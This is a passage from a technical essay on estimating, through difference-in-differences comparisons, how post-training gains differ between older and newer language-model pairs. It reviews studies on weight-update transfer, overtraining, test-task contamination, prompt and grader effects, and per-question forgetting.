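| IFEval (obeying instructions) | 3.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 | −2.8 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 5.4 | 1.7 | −1.3 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | −0.2 | −5.6 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 0.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8.0 | 5.1 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 7.9 |

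The newer recipe accounts for most of the gap on MATH and none of it on IFEval. The triple difference assumes that a better recipe helps equally on both kinds of task, but the recipe's contribution ranges from −5.6 to 15.9 points across these five tests, even though all of them are meant to measure general ability. A researcher who used MATH as the time-invariant control for a set of factual questions would probably subtract far too much.

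GPQA shows the opposite danger, that a small D can be mistaken for evidence that the two pairs gained equally for the same reasons. D is only 0.2 points because, in the exchange, the newer recipe does worse than the older one on the older base model, which offsets a positive interaction. Lin and colleagues give no error bars for these scores, and GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so part of this pattern may be noise.

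### A second exchange and some invented facts

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025) at Meta ran half of the same experiment in *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing*. They added the Llama 3.0 post-training update to the Llama 3.1 base model but not the reverse, so their results cannot separate the effect of the recipe from the interaction. For the 8-billion-parameter models, changing the base model raised scores by 1.3 points on MATH and 6.1 on IFEval, close to the 1.1 and 6.7 in the other study. The recipe and interaction together changed scores by +20.8 points on MATH and −0.8 on IFEval, compared with +20.4 and −2.8 in the other study.

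The larger, 70-billion-parameter models show a similar split on MATH, where the newer base model contributed −0.2 points and everything else contributed 16.4. On IFEval, the newer base model contributed 2.4 points and everything else contributed 3.8, so the finding that the newer recipe added nothing on IFEval does not hold for the larger models.

Cao and colleagues also tested something close to the equal-gains assumption by predicting each combined model's score as the newer base model's score plus the older pair's gain. Across more than 500 measurements at each size, the predictions explained over 99% of the variation in the actual scores, and the actual scores averaged about 98% of the predicted ones.

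That fit is less impressive than it sounds, because scores range from near zero on some tests to above 90 on others, and any prediction that ranks the tests correctly by difficulty will explain most of that variation. Individual predictions can still be far off. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts 38.7 on MATH and 60.6 on API-Bank, a test of software tool use, but the real scores were 49.8 and 82.9. Some of the base scores in these calculations are implausibly low, so the errors may come from how the team tested the base models rather than from unequal gains.

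Neither study states a knowledge cutoff for either Llama version, so the difference in vintage is uncertain. Both versions date from 2024, and any difference is probably much smaller than the four years between the hypothetical pairs.

In another experiment, Cao and colleagues did create a known difference in knowledge. They wrote a biography of an invented neuroscientist called Dr. Fantasy and continued pretraining the Llama 3.1 base models on it. Then they added the ordinary Llama 3.1 update, which came from post-training that had never involved this character. At both model sizes, the resulting model answered 76.7% of 60 questions about him correctly, while Meta's released assistant answered none correctly. Meta's released 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant, which was also one of the models tested, graded the answers and was given the biography to check them against.

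This is a small version of the time-sensitive case because it applies the same update to base models with and without the relevant facts. It supports the idea that post-training can make knowledge usable without supplying it. The study does not report how the extended base models did on the 60 questions before the update, so readers cannot calculate their gain or D. If those models could already answer the questions with a suitable prompt, the difference existed before post-training.

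The facts were also much easier to learn than ordinary news, since the smaller model trained on at least 64,000 tokens for a biography of a few pages and must have seen it many times. The extra pretraining also lowered the smaller model's score from 69.5 to 60.4 on HumanEval, a programming test, and from 68.8 to 61.6 on mathematics problems in several languages, though its MMLU score barely changed.

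### The same fine-tuning on five checkpoints

Training every base model on the same data avoids the approximation. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, each on the same 220,000 examples of worked mathematics from Tülu 3. Three of the checkpoints come from general pretraining on web text. The other two come from mid-training, a later stage in which Ai2 used selected web pages and specialised data to improve the model's science and mathematics.

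| Checkpoint | GSM8K before → after | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 steps | 13.2 → 45.1 | 31.9 | 1.69 | −1.2 |
| 600,000 steps | 19.4 → 50.7 | 31.3 | 1.45 | 6.0 |
| 929,000 steps, end of general pretraining | 24.4 → 60.4 | 36.0 | 1.55 | 10.2 |
| 6,000 steps into mid-training | 64.5 → 75.7 | 11.2 | 0.54 | 19.8 |
| 12,000 steps, end of mid-training | 65.5 → 75.5 | 10.0 | 0.48 | 16.4 |

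Tripling the amount of general pretraining hardly changed the gain on GSM8K. This mildly supports the assumption of equal gains for models that differ only in how long they trained on the same kind of text. But the gain then fell by 24.8 points within 6,000 steps of mid-training, even though the recipe was identical and the answers to the word problems don't change over time.

A ceiling effect cannot easily explain why the gain fell. In log-odds, which give more weight to improvements near 100%, the gain still dropped from 1.55 to 0.54. Fine-tuning corrected 48% of the third checkpoint's errors but only 32% of the fourth's. Higher scores were also possible, since Ai2's assistant version of OLMo 2 reached 85.3.

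Partial treatment is a more likely explanation. Mid-training raised the base score by 40.1 points, but after fine-tuning the fourth checkpoint led the third by only 15.3, presumably because the specialised data had already taught some of the skills that fine-tuning teaches. A recent model with a mid-training stage could therefore gain much less from fine-tuning than an older model without one.

MATH500, a sample of the competition problems, seems to contradict this, since its gain almost doubled from the third checkpoint to the fourth. This may be because Lin and colleagues tested GSM8K with eight worked examples in the prompt but MATH500 with none. The MATH500 base score stayed almost flat, at 11.4 before mid-training and 11.6 during it. But on the full MATH test, with four worked examples, the base score rose from 5.7 to 17.5 between the third checkpoint and one taken 1,000 steps after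 the fourth.

Mid-training had therefore improved the model's mathematics, but the MATH500 prompt may not have elicited this improvement until fine-tuning taught the model how to answer. If the base score on MATH500 had risen by the same 11.8 points, the gain would have fallen slightly instead of growing. The two tests use different scoring rules, so this is only a rough check. Another possible explanation is that harder problems require both kinds of training. Retesting the five base checkpoints on MATH500 with worked examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

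### When an added update fails

The researchers had fine-tuned every checkpoint directly, so they could compare direct fine-tuning with adding an update from another checkpoint. Adding updates worked well between the two mid-training checkpoints. With the first checkpoint's update, the second scored 77.1 on GSM8K, slightly above the 75.5 it scored after direct fine-tuning.

Transferring updates worked badly between more distant checkpoints. The update from 300,000 steps cut the final checkpoint's score from 65.5 to 19.6. In the other direction, the final checkpoint's update lowered the earliest checkpoint's score from 13.2 to 11.9, while fine-tuning that checkpoint directly raised it to 45.1. Even within general pretraining, the update from 929,000 steps added only 5.6 points to the checkpoint at 600,000 steps, which gained 31.3 from its own fine-tuning.

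These failures can reverse the sign of D. The update from 6,000 steps into mid-training raised its own base model's score by 11.2 points and lowered the score of the checkpoint at the end of general pretraining by 1.8. A researcher relying on this exchange would conclude that the later base model gains 13.0 points more from post-training. When Lin and colleagues trained both models directly, the earlier one gained 24.8 points more.

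How well an update transfers also depends on the task. Adding the full update from Ai2's assistant to the checkpoint at the end of general pretraining raised the checkpoint's IFEval score from 15.7 to 68.3, not far below the assistant's 75.6. Its GSM8K score reached only 40.2, compared with 85.3 for the assistant. Incomplete transfer can therefore bias D by different amounts on different tasks, so subtracting a control task would not remove the bias.

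Lin and colleagues suggest that transfer works best when two models are linearly connected, meaning roughly that mixing their weights in any proportion would still give a model that performs well. They also suggest that stronger base models make better use of an update transferred from another model. In this experiment, though, the strongest checkpoints are also the closest together, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

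Cao and colleagues explain that two models can exchange updates only if they have the same number of layers, the same dimensions and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Even models that meet these conditions may not have corresponding weights if they started from different random values, because the same feature can end up in a different place in each network.

So weight exchange works between similar models, where it is least useful for studying stale knowledge. Llama 3.0 and 3.1 are probably close because they share much of their design and training, which also limits how much their knowledge can differ. A base model from 2020 and one from 2024 would usually have different tokenizers, different weight dimensions and separate training runs, so researchers have to run the same post-training on each.

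Another approach might be to transfer the measured effect of post-training instead of the weights. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested a version of this on seven model pairs. They measured how much a model's answer shifted when the prompt gave it a different persona, such as a person with a higher tolerance for risk, and how post-training changed that shift for each of 57 personal attributes. They then used the pattern of changes from one pair to predict another's.

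In 40 of 42 cases, the borrowed pattern, adjusted only for overall strength, did worse than assuming that post-training had changed every attribute by the same factor. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but did not help significantly. Borrowing did not help even between Llama 3.1 and Tülu, which share a base model. The study concerns personas rather than accuracy, but its results are a reason to measure each pair's gain directly.

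### Longer pretraining and harder fine-tuning

Even the same post-training can affect two base models differently, because recent models have usually trained on far more text. Meta used 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 2 7B and 15 trillion for Llama 3 8B, according to *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025). Springer and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an earlier model from Ai2, on a public set of assistant dialogues. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token model scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on standard tests such as ARC.

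Comparing those two checkpoints would give a negative D on the standard tests, with no contribution from staleness, because the longer-trained model starts higher and finishes lower. With two real vintages, the same effect would reduce the recent pair's gain and could hide some of the gain that the older pair lost to staleness.

Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens. OLMo-7B may not have been trained for long enough to show it, since it had seen only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with roughly 3,000 for OLMo-1B and about 1,900 for Llama 3 8B.

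Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. They derived this for a simplified linear network that learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the network's error by σ². If random noise with variance γ² then disturbs every weight, the new feature adds 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network. More pretraining therefore helps the disturbed network only while the features it learns have strength σ greater than 2dγ².

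The OLMo-1B checkpoints all came from one training run in which the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell over time, so later checkpoints had both seen more text and reached a lower learning rate. To separate these two effects, Springer and colleagues trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters for different lengths of time and reduced the learning rate to zero in each. The longer-trained models were again more sensitive. Even with the best fine-tuning learning rate chosen for each model, very long pretraining eventually worsened the 30-million-parameter models' results on the fine-tuning task itself for two of six datasets.

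Later work suggests that the falling learning rate is a cause. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) examined SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers held the learning rate steady for most of pretraining and lowered it near the end. The model's sensitivity to noise in its weights stayed flat during the steady phase and rose sharply once the rate fell. Forgetting during fine-tuning rose at the same point. They describe this evidence as correlational, and they worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

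A controlled experiment by Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, gives stronger support. They pretrained 8-billion-parameter models at a constant learning rate, then either kept it constant during mid-training or lowered it to zero. The constant-rate model scored 2.1 points lower than the other before fine-tuning and 2.5 points higher afterwards, with each fine-tuned at its best learning rate. The averages before and after fine-tuning come from different tests, so subtracting one gap from the other does not give D. But the models' order reversed because of the learning-rate schedule, which is unrelated to the age of their knowledge.

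Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates during fine-tuning caused more forgetting even when models fitted the fine-tuning data equally well, and that base models from late in pretraining were more vulnerable. If two base models share one recipe, a rate that suits the older model might therefore damage the recent one. Tuning the rate separately for each would be fairer, but the recipes would then differ in one setting. A researcher could fine-tune both base models at several rates and see whether D changes.

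The OLMo 2 checkpoint experiment used the same learning rate throughout, so greater sensitivity after mid-training may partly explain the smaller gains on GSM8K. This is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same fine-tuning raised MATH500 scores more for later checkpoints than for earlier ones.

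## What released model pairs show

Many developers publish both a base model and its post-trained version, so released pairs are the easiest material to obtain for a difference-in-differences comparison. They are also the least controlled, because an older and a newer pair usually differ in size, amount of training, pretraining text and recipe, as well as age. Two problems are large enough to change the sign of D. Recent base models have often been trained on the test task, and base models are hard to test fairly.

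### The same fine-tuning for 56 base models

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures how much such training matters. The researchers collected 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained between March 2021 and June 2024. They split the models at November 2023, around when developers' technical reports began to mention pretraining practices that amount to preparing for tests. They tested every model on MMLU's exam questions and GSM8K's school math word problems, with five worked examples in the prompt.

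Newer models have often used more computation, which raises scores by itself. To hold computation fixed, the researchers fitted the regression

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

where A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining (about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens), r is the score from random guessing and ε is noise. Accuracy stays at r until log C passes a threshold c, then rises in proportion to log C at a rate α. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal computation.

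That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was only about half a percentage point in size on both tests and was not statistically significant.

D is the gap after training minus the gap before, so here it is about −8 points on MMLU and −19 on GSM8K. The paper's appendix estimates nearly the same quantity directly by regressing each model's change in score on its date, with a more flexible curve for computation. The newer models gained 7.1 points less on MMLU (standard error 1.8) and 16.8 less on GSM8K (standard error 3.2).

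The equal-gains assumption therefore fails badly on these tests, even though both groups had the same fine-tuning data and the answers to school word problems do not go out of date. Suppose stale knowledge reduced an older pair's gain by 10 points on a set of questions. If recent models had as much practice on those questions as on MMLU, D would be about 2 points instead of 10. If they had as much practice as on GSM8K, D would be about −9, and the older pair would appear to have benefited more from post-training.

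Computation still explained 99% of the variation in MMLU scores after heavy fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had not simply erased real differences between the models. The standard learning rate lowered the scores of several recent models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, and the researchers used a lower one for those. To further check whether the learning rates favored the older models, they chose the best of five rates for each newer model and left the older models' rates alone. The gap on MMLU moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points.

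The date in this regression also doesn't measure how recent a model's knowledge is. Pythia counts as a model from October 2022, although its training text ends in 2020. Splitting the same 56 models into those trained mainly on English and those trained on both English and Chinese gives similar results. The bilingual models lead by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K until fine-tuning closes the gap. Several of them date from before November 2023. Differences in developers' methods probably matter more than a model's age, which is only a rough guide to those methods.

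To test whether practice could produce gaps of this size, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the older models for one pass through the data and compared them with the originals. The copies scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly larger leads than the newer models had. Fine-tuning both groups again reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test. Practice is therefore enough to create the gap, but the experiment cannot show that every recent model had such practice, because most developers keep their pretraining data private.

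### Knowing an answer and choosing its letter

MMLU tests both knowledge and the ability to read four lettered options and reply with a letter, so a lead on it may come from either. In a cloze test, the prompt omits the options, and the model's choice is the answer to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched MMLU to the cloze format, the newer models' lead fell from 6.8 points to a statistically insignificant 0.8.

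They also made the opposite change, adding lettered options to ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format. The two groups had scored about the same in the cloze format, but with lettered options the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points. Fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions reduced these gaps to around a point. If the newer models had memorised the tests, they would probably lead in the cloze format too. The paper concludes that the newer models are mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions and do not necessarily know more.

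All the Pythia models scored no better than chance on MMLU before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, their scores followed the same trend as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, two newer families, at equal compute. Much of the knowledge was already in the base models, but the lettered answer format kept it from showing in their scores.

The amount of practice also varies between tests, which is a problem for the triple difference. On five harder tests the newer models led by 1.4 to 3.6 points before fine-tuning and by 0 to 2.4 afterwards, so D was between about −0.3 and −1.5. D was this small partly because the fine-tuning data suited these tests less well. MMLU-Pro, for example, has ten options per question, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. Cutting MMLU-Pro to four options changed D from −1.2 to −3.3.

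Suppose practice lowers D by 1 point on a time-sensitive set and by 19 points on a time-invariant control such as GSM8K. If staleness lowers the older pair's score on the time-sensitive set by 10 points, then D is 9 on that set and −19 on the control, so T is 28. Practice has made the effect of staleness look almost three times as large as it is. Using the same question format in both sets would remove at least the part of this error caused by differences in format.

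### Where the practice comes from

Some developers deliberately include instruction-like text in pretraining. According to their technical reports, the pretraining data for Qwen, OLMo 1.7 and MAP-Neo includes instruction data. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their pretraining text to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 teams instead tried different mixtures of text and compared the resulting models on benchmarks, which favours text that resembles the tests even if nobody adds test questions.

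Recent models can also pick up practice by accident from AI-written web pages, but most of the growth in these pages that Visokay and colleagues measured came after developers had collected text for the models in this sample. Deliberate additions are therefore the more likely cause here, though web text could matter much more for a base model from 2026. In the OLMo 2 checkpoints, the gain on GSM8K fell by 24.8 points within 6,000 steps of mid-training, which also suggests that a small amount of selected data can have a large effect.

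Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 36 released instruction-tuned and chat models and found that the newer ones led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. Subtracting the base models' gaps of 7.3 and 19.1 gives D values of −1.0 and −3.7. These figures are rough because the two samples do not contain matching sets of models, but they are much closer to zero than −8 and −19.

The likely reason is that post-training recipes changed too. Post-training for early chat models such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat mainly aimed to produce answers people would prefer in conversation, while later recipes explicitly aim to raise benchmark scores. The older base models had more room to improve at taking tests, but their post-training did little to improve this skill. In released pairs, a stronger recent recipe can therefore nearly cancel the effect of partial treatment on D.

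### Reinforcement learning with random rewards

Practice during pretraining can also make a later gain larger, if it leaves a model with abilities that it rarely uses. A result from reinforcement learning may be an example. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose by about 21 points, compared with about 29 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. The same spurious rewards did little or nothing for most Llama and OLMo models.

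Shao and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model had learned in pretraining to reason by writing code, and that almost any reinforcement learning made it do so more often. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose instead that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen reproduced the rest word for word more than half the time, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never could. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised, only correct rewards produced steady improvement.

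The two explanations are compatible, and in both the gain comes from an ability the base model acquired in pretraining. The recent pair's gain is too small if that ability already shows in the base score, as with the multiple-choice practice, and too large if post-training has to bring it out. A researcher could mistake the larger gain for evidence of a better recipe. When both pairs use reinforcement learning, a second run with random rewards would be a useful control, because any improvement it produces cannot come from information in the rewards.

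### Gains that change with the prompt

D would depend on how the researcher tested the models even if pretraining had given neither base model any practice. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared eight base models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters, with their post-trained versions. They allowed twenty attempts per question and counted it as solved if any attempt was right.

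On GSM8K without worked examples, the Llama 3 70B base model solved 90.8% of the problems, and its post-trained version scored 32.7 points lower. With eight worked examples, the base model solved 95.4% and the post-trained one 91.5%. Changing only the prompt therefore moved the measured gain from −32.7 to −3.9 points. The other large models also showed small losses with examples. Some of the smaller models went from a loss without examples to a slight gain with them.

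The two kinds of model also produced their attempts differently, so this result does not show that post-training damages mathematical ability. For base models, Munjal and colleagues took several likely first tokens and continued each with the most probable text. For post-trained models, they sampled every token at random. Variety also helps when a model gets twenty attempts, so a post-trained model that gives nearly the same answer each time benefits little from the extra attempts. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

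Worked examples also affected the base models differently. On GSM8K, they raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model's score from 56.7 to 73.9 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 97.7 to 93.0. If a researcher treated Llama as the older base model and Qwen3-8B as the recent one, and the post-trained scores stayed the same, adding the examples would raise D by 21.9 points.

The estimate also depends on the grader. On MATH-500, a program decides whether a mathematical expression matches the correct answer, and strict formatting rules can reject correct work. With the standard grader, the gain was +7.2 points for Llama 3 70B and −10.8 for Qwen3-14B, so D was −18.0. With a second grader, Math-Verify, the gains were +3.6 and −0.8, so D was −4.4. Switching graders therefore removed more than three quarters of the apparent difference between the pairs.

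Munjal and colleagues also report that base models outscored their post-trained versions in six of eight pairs on MedCalc, a test of clinical calculations. However, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B have identical scores in six of the seven question categories, which looks like a copying error, and their pairs show the two largest drops after post-training. Without those pairs, the base model led in four of six.

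### Base scores that are too low to believe

Cao and colleagues transferred post-training updates between Llama 3.0 and 3.1, and their results are a clearer warning. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 base model scores 50.3 on GSM8K, while the 70-billion-parameter base model scores 4.4, even though it is ahead on most of the other tests. After post-training, the 8-billion-parameter model scores 81.4 and the 70-billion-parameter model scores 93.3.

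The larger model could probably solve more than 4% of these problems before post-training. In the study by Munjal and colleagues, a Llama 3 base model of the same size solved more than 90% within twenty attempts. If each attempt had a 4.4% chance of success on every question, twenty independent attempts would solve about 59%. The larger model probably scored low because it did not give its answers in a form the grader could read, or kept writing after the answer.

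The GPQA scores support the same conclusion. The test has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. The 8-billion-parameter base models score 5.1 and 6.3, and the 70-billion-parameter base models score 14.3 and 22.8. A model that scores well below chance on a multiple-choice test is usually failing to give answers the grader can use.

Such errors matter most when they affect one base model more than the other. Any fall in the base score between versions adds directly to D. The table shows how much of D comes from the base scores and how much from the post-trained scores, for some of the results Cao and colleagues published.

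| Test and model size | Base, 3.0 → 3.1 | Post-trained, 3.0 → 3.1 | D | Part from base scores | Part from post-trained scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, 8B | 25.3 → 24.8 | 48.9 → 82.1 | 33.7 | 0.5 | 33.2 |
| API-Bank, 70B | 37.9 → 13.3 | 85.2 → 90.0 | 29.4 | 24.6 | 4.8 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 50.3 → 50.0 | 81.4 → 84.2 | 3.1 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| GSM8K, 70B | 4.4 → 1.3 | 93.3 → 95.4 | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
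| MATH, 8B | 10.4 → 11.3 | 27.6 → 49.7 | 21.2 | −0.9 | 22.1 |
| MATH, 70B | 27.5 → 16.2 | 50.0 → 66.2 | 27.5 | 11.3 | 16.2 |

On API-Bank, the tool-use test, D is around 30 points at both sizes, but for different reasons, so the match is not clearly a replication. In the small models, D is large because the 3.1 assistant is much better than the 3.0 one. In the large models, the two assistants are less than 5 points apart, and 24.6 of the 29.4 points come from the fall in the base score.

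The exchanged model's score suggests that this fall does not reflect a real loss of ability. With the 3.0 update, the 3.1 base model scored 82.9, compared with 85.2 for the original 3.0 assistant. The same update thus narrowed the gap between the two base models from 24.6 points to 2.3. Either the newer base model had lost an ability that the update fully restored, or it was about as capable as the older one and its earlier score understated this. The very low GSM8K scores make the second explanation more plausible.

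GSM8K also shows that D can look plausible even when the scores behind it are wrong. The 70-billion-parameter pairs have gains of 88.9 and 94.1 points. Neither gain is believable, but D is only 5.2 because most of the large error in the two base models' scores cancels.

### Ways to test a base model

The simplest remedy is to use the same prompt, worked examples and grader for all four models, but these may still suit one base model better than the other, as the worked examples did for Llama and Qwen. This bias may well be related to vintage, because a recent base model was trained on more question-and-answer text.

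Another option is to find the best prompt for each model. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) did a simple version of this across nearly 30 model pairs in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They gave base models worked examples to teach them the format, and gave post-trained models an instruction without examples. They had found that coding models seemed to have forgotten a lot of general knowledge when given a chat-style prompt without examples, and that much of this apparent loss disappeared with worked examples.

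A researcher who picks each model's best prompt using the test questions will overestimate its score, and the error grows with the number of prompts tried. The prompts should therefore be chosen on separate questions. A good prompt also provides some of the help that post-training would, which reduces the measured gains. The reduction may be larger for the older pair, whose base model has had less practice. D is then the difference between the two pairs in how much post-training adds beyond a well-chosen prompt.

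Worked examples are also unsuitable for some alignment tests. An example of an honest answer may make the base model more honest, so its score no longer describes how it behaves by default. Harmon and colleagues therefore ran their truthfulness and safety tests only on pairs where both models were already instruction-tuned. A researcher who wants to know how post-training changes a base model's honesty has to test the base model. They suggest that the examples in such a test could demonstrate only the question-and-answer format, without revealing what a good answer contains.

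Likelihood scoring does not use written answers, so a base model loses no points for rambling. But the researcher must still choose between comparing letters and comparing full answers, and for ARC-Challenge this choice changed the newer models' lead from almost nothing to 12 points. Comparing full answers reduces the advantage of multiple-choice practice, but it can penalise post-trained models whose preferred wording has changed, as may have happened to the 1930 model in *Chronologic*. Likelihood scoring also works poorly for mathematics, where a model may need to write out several steps before it can answer.

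A less strict grader can help with written answers. Harmon and colleagues found that coding models sometimes stored the right answer in a variable and printed it, and the usual pattern-matching program could not extract answers in that form. They used another language model to extract the answers instead, which mostly corrected outliers and left the general trends unchanged. Because that model was also given the correct answer, it might have marked too many unclear replies as correct, and base models probably give more unclear replies.

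Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before the test. Their results suggest that this evens out how much the models have practiced the task better than a prompt can. However, the fine-tuning is itself post-training. If a researcher fine-tunes a base model on multiple-choice questions and uses the result as the starting point, the gain measured from there no longer includes learning to answer such questions. This helps in studying a recipe's other effects, but it would hide the benefit of a recipe that mainly taught the format.

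No single method removes every bias, so computing D with at least two is sensible. For Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-14B on MATH-500, D is negative under both graders, but its size varies so much between them that reporting either figure alone would be unwise.

### What averages hide

A gain is the difference between two averages, so a small gain can result from large changes that offset each other. *SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) looked for such changes in 81 pairs of base models and their instruction-tuned versions. A language model labelled the skills that each of 9,523 test questions required, and the researchers grouped the labels into 100 skills. They fitted a statistical model to the answers of 3,811 language models to estimate each language model's mastery of every skill from 0 to 1.

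On average, the instruction-tuned models scored more than 0.01 higher on 38 skills and more than 0.01 lower on 36. Only 14 of the differences were statistically significant after correction for testing 100 skills at once. Eleven were improvements, mostly in following instructions, and the other three were declines of at most 0.06. The largest average improvement was 0.126, on skills that came mainly from IFEval.

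Across these pairs, post-training reliably improved instruction following and had small or mixed effects on most other skills. When two pairs each gain little on factual questions, D is the difference between two small numbers, and a modest error in either base score can determine its sign. The estimates also depend on the accuracy of the skill labels. Human annotators accepted about 84% of a sample of the labels, and wrong labels make it harder to distinguish one skill from another.

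Harmon and colleagues compared answers to individual questions before and after post-training. They counted a question as lost if a model answered it correctly before and incorrectly after, and as gained if the reverse happened. Apart from a correction for guessing, the change in average score is the share of questions gained minus the share lost.

| Pair | Lost (%) | Gained (%) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
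| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 10.8 | 11.4 | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 8.2 | 11.0 | +2.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction-tuned | 6.7 | 8.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on reasoning by DeepSeek | 9.3 | 15.4 | +6.1 |

The instruction-tuned Llama model's average score barely changed, although more than a fifth of its answers switched between right and wrong. The model in the last row starts from the same Llama base model, so errors in the base score cannot explain the 5.5-point difference between the two recipes. Most of that difference comes from answers that went from wrong to right, since about the same share went from right to wrong under both recipes.

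A lost question does not necessarily mean lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues point out that the model may still have the information but fail to express it. One mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, lost 21.4% of the questions, mainly because it ignored the requested format and sometimes produced random text in several languages. (The loss of facts that have a date is a separate subject, with experiments of its own.)

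Guessing also creates false changes. If a model guesses on a four-option question twice, it may be right the first time and wrong the second without having forgotten anything. The researchers estimate the share of lost questions that guessing would produce as

[(1 − a) / (k − 1)] × (1 − b)

where a and b are the accuracy before and after post-training and k is the number of options. The first factor is the share of questions that the model got right by luck before post-training, and the second is the share that it gets wrong afterwards. They subtract this from the observed losses and make a similar correction to the gains.

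For a model that scores 60% on four-option questions both before and after post-training, the correction is 5.3 points. That is probably too small, because it assumes that the model will later answer 60% of its lucky guesses correctly, as if they were ordinary questions. A model that did not know an answer before post-training may well not know it afterwards. In this example, the model would know 46.7% of the answers and guess the other 53.3%. If it guessed on the same questions each time, it would go from right to wrong on 53.3% × ¼ × ¾, or 10% of all questions, by chance alone, and the correction would remove only about half of these false losses. When Harmon and colleagues counted only answers that agreed between two repeated runs, the overall trends stayed the same, so guessing is unlikely to account for the whole pattern.

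The changes also differ between subjects. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3% of the questions in the culture category, which covers sports and film recommendations, and gained only 3.9%. In mathematics it lost 7.3% and gained 19.3%. Its overall change of 0.6 points combines a fall of 21.4 points in culture with a rise of 12.0 in mathematics.

The triple difference allows for this as long as both pairs show the same pattern. Qwen2.5 7B does not quite match, since it fell by 11.3 points in culture and rose by 14.8 in mathematics. If a researcher treated Llama as the older pair, culture as the time-sensitive set and mathematics as the time-invariant one, D would be 10.1 points in culture and 2.8 in mathematics, and T would be 7.3. But both model families date from 2024, so a large effect of stale knowledge is unlikely. Repeated runs of the culture questions also vary by 2 or 3 points,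 and a difference between the two companies' recipes or between the base models' test scores could easily produce a T of this size.

Records of individual answers can help test whether staleness is responsible. If it is, most of the recent pair's extra gains should be on questions about facts from after the older model's vintage, and the older post-trained model should answer those questions with information that was once correct. If the extra gains are spread evenly over old and new facts, a better recipe or a difference in testing is more likely. Harmon and colleagues have published their models' answers to every question, so a researcher could try this by dating each fact, without training or running any model.

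## How post-training itself changes answers about dated facts

Dating each fact helps explain a model's answers only if the model's knowledge stopped changing when pretraining ended. The difference-in-differences design assumes it did, but post-training can break this assumption by adding newer facts, changing which year's answer the model reports, teaching it to guess or decline, or changing how it turns stored information into an answer. Several of these effects are largest on time-sensitive questions, where the triple difference would wrongly count them as staleness.

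### Recent facts in the tuning data

For example, the pretraining text for Meta's Llama 2 ends in September 2022, but some of its tuning data dates from as late as July 2023. Finland became NATO's 31st member in April 2023, so the base model could have learned of only 30 members, while the chat model could have learned of the 31st from a tuning example. A similar gap between pretraining and tuning dates might also explain some of the partial cutoffs in LLMLagBench.

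If an older pair's tuning data supplies the answers to 4 in every 100 time-sensitive questions, the pair's gain rises by up to 4 points and D falls by the same amount. For the recent pair, the direction of the error depends on the answer key. If the key is newer than the recent base model, later facts in the tuning data raise that pair's gain and make D too large. If the key is the same age as the base model, a post-trained model that has learned of a later change gives the newer answer and is marked wrong, which makes D too small.

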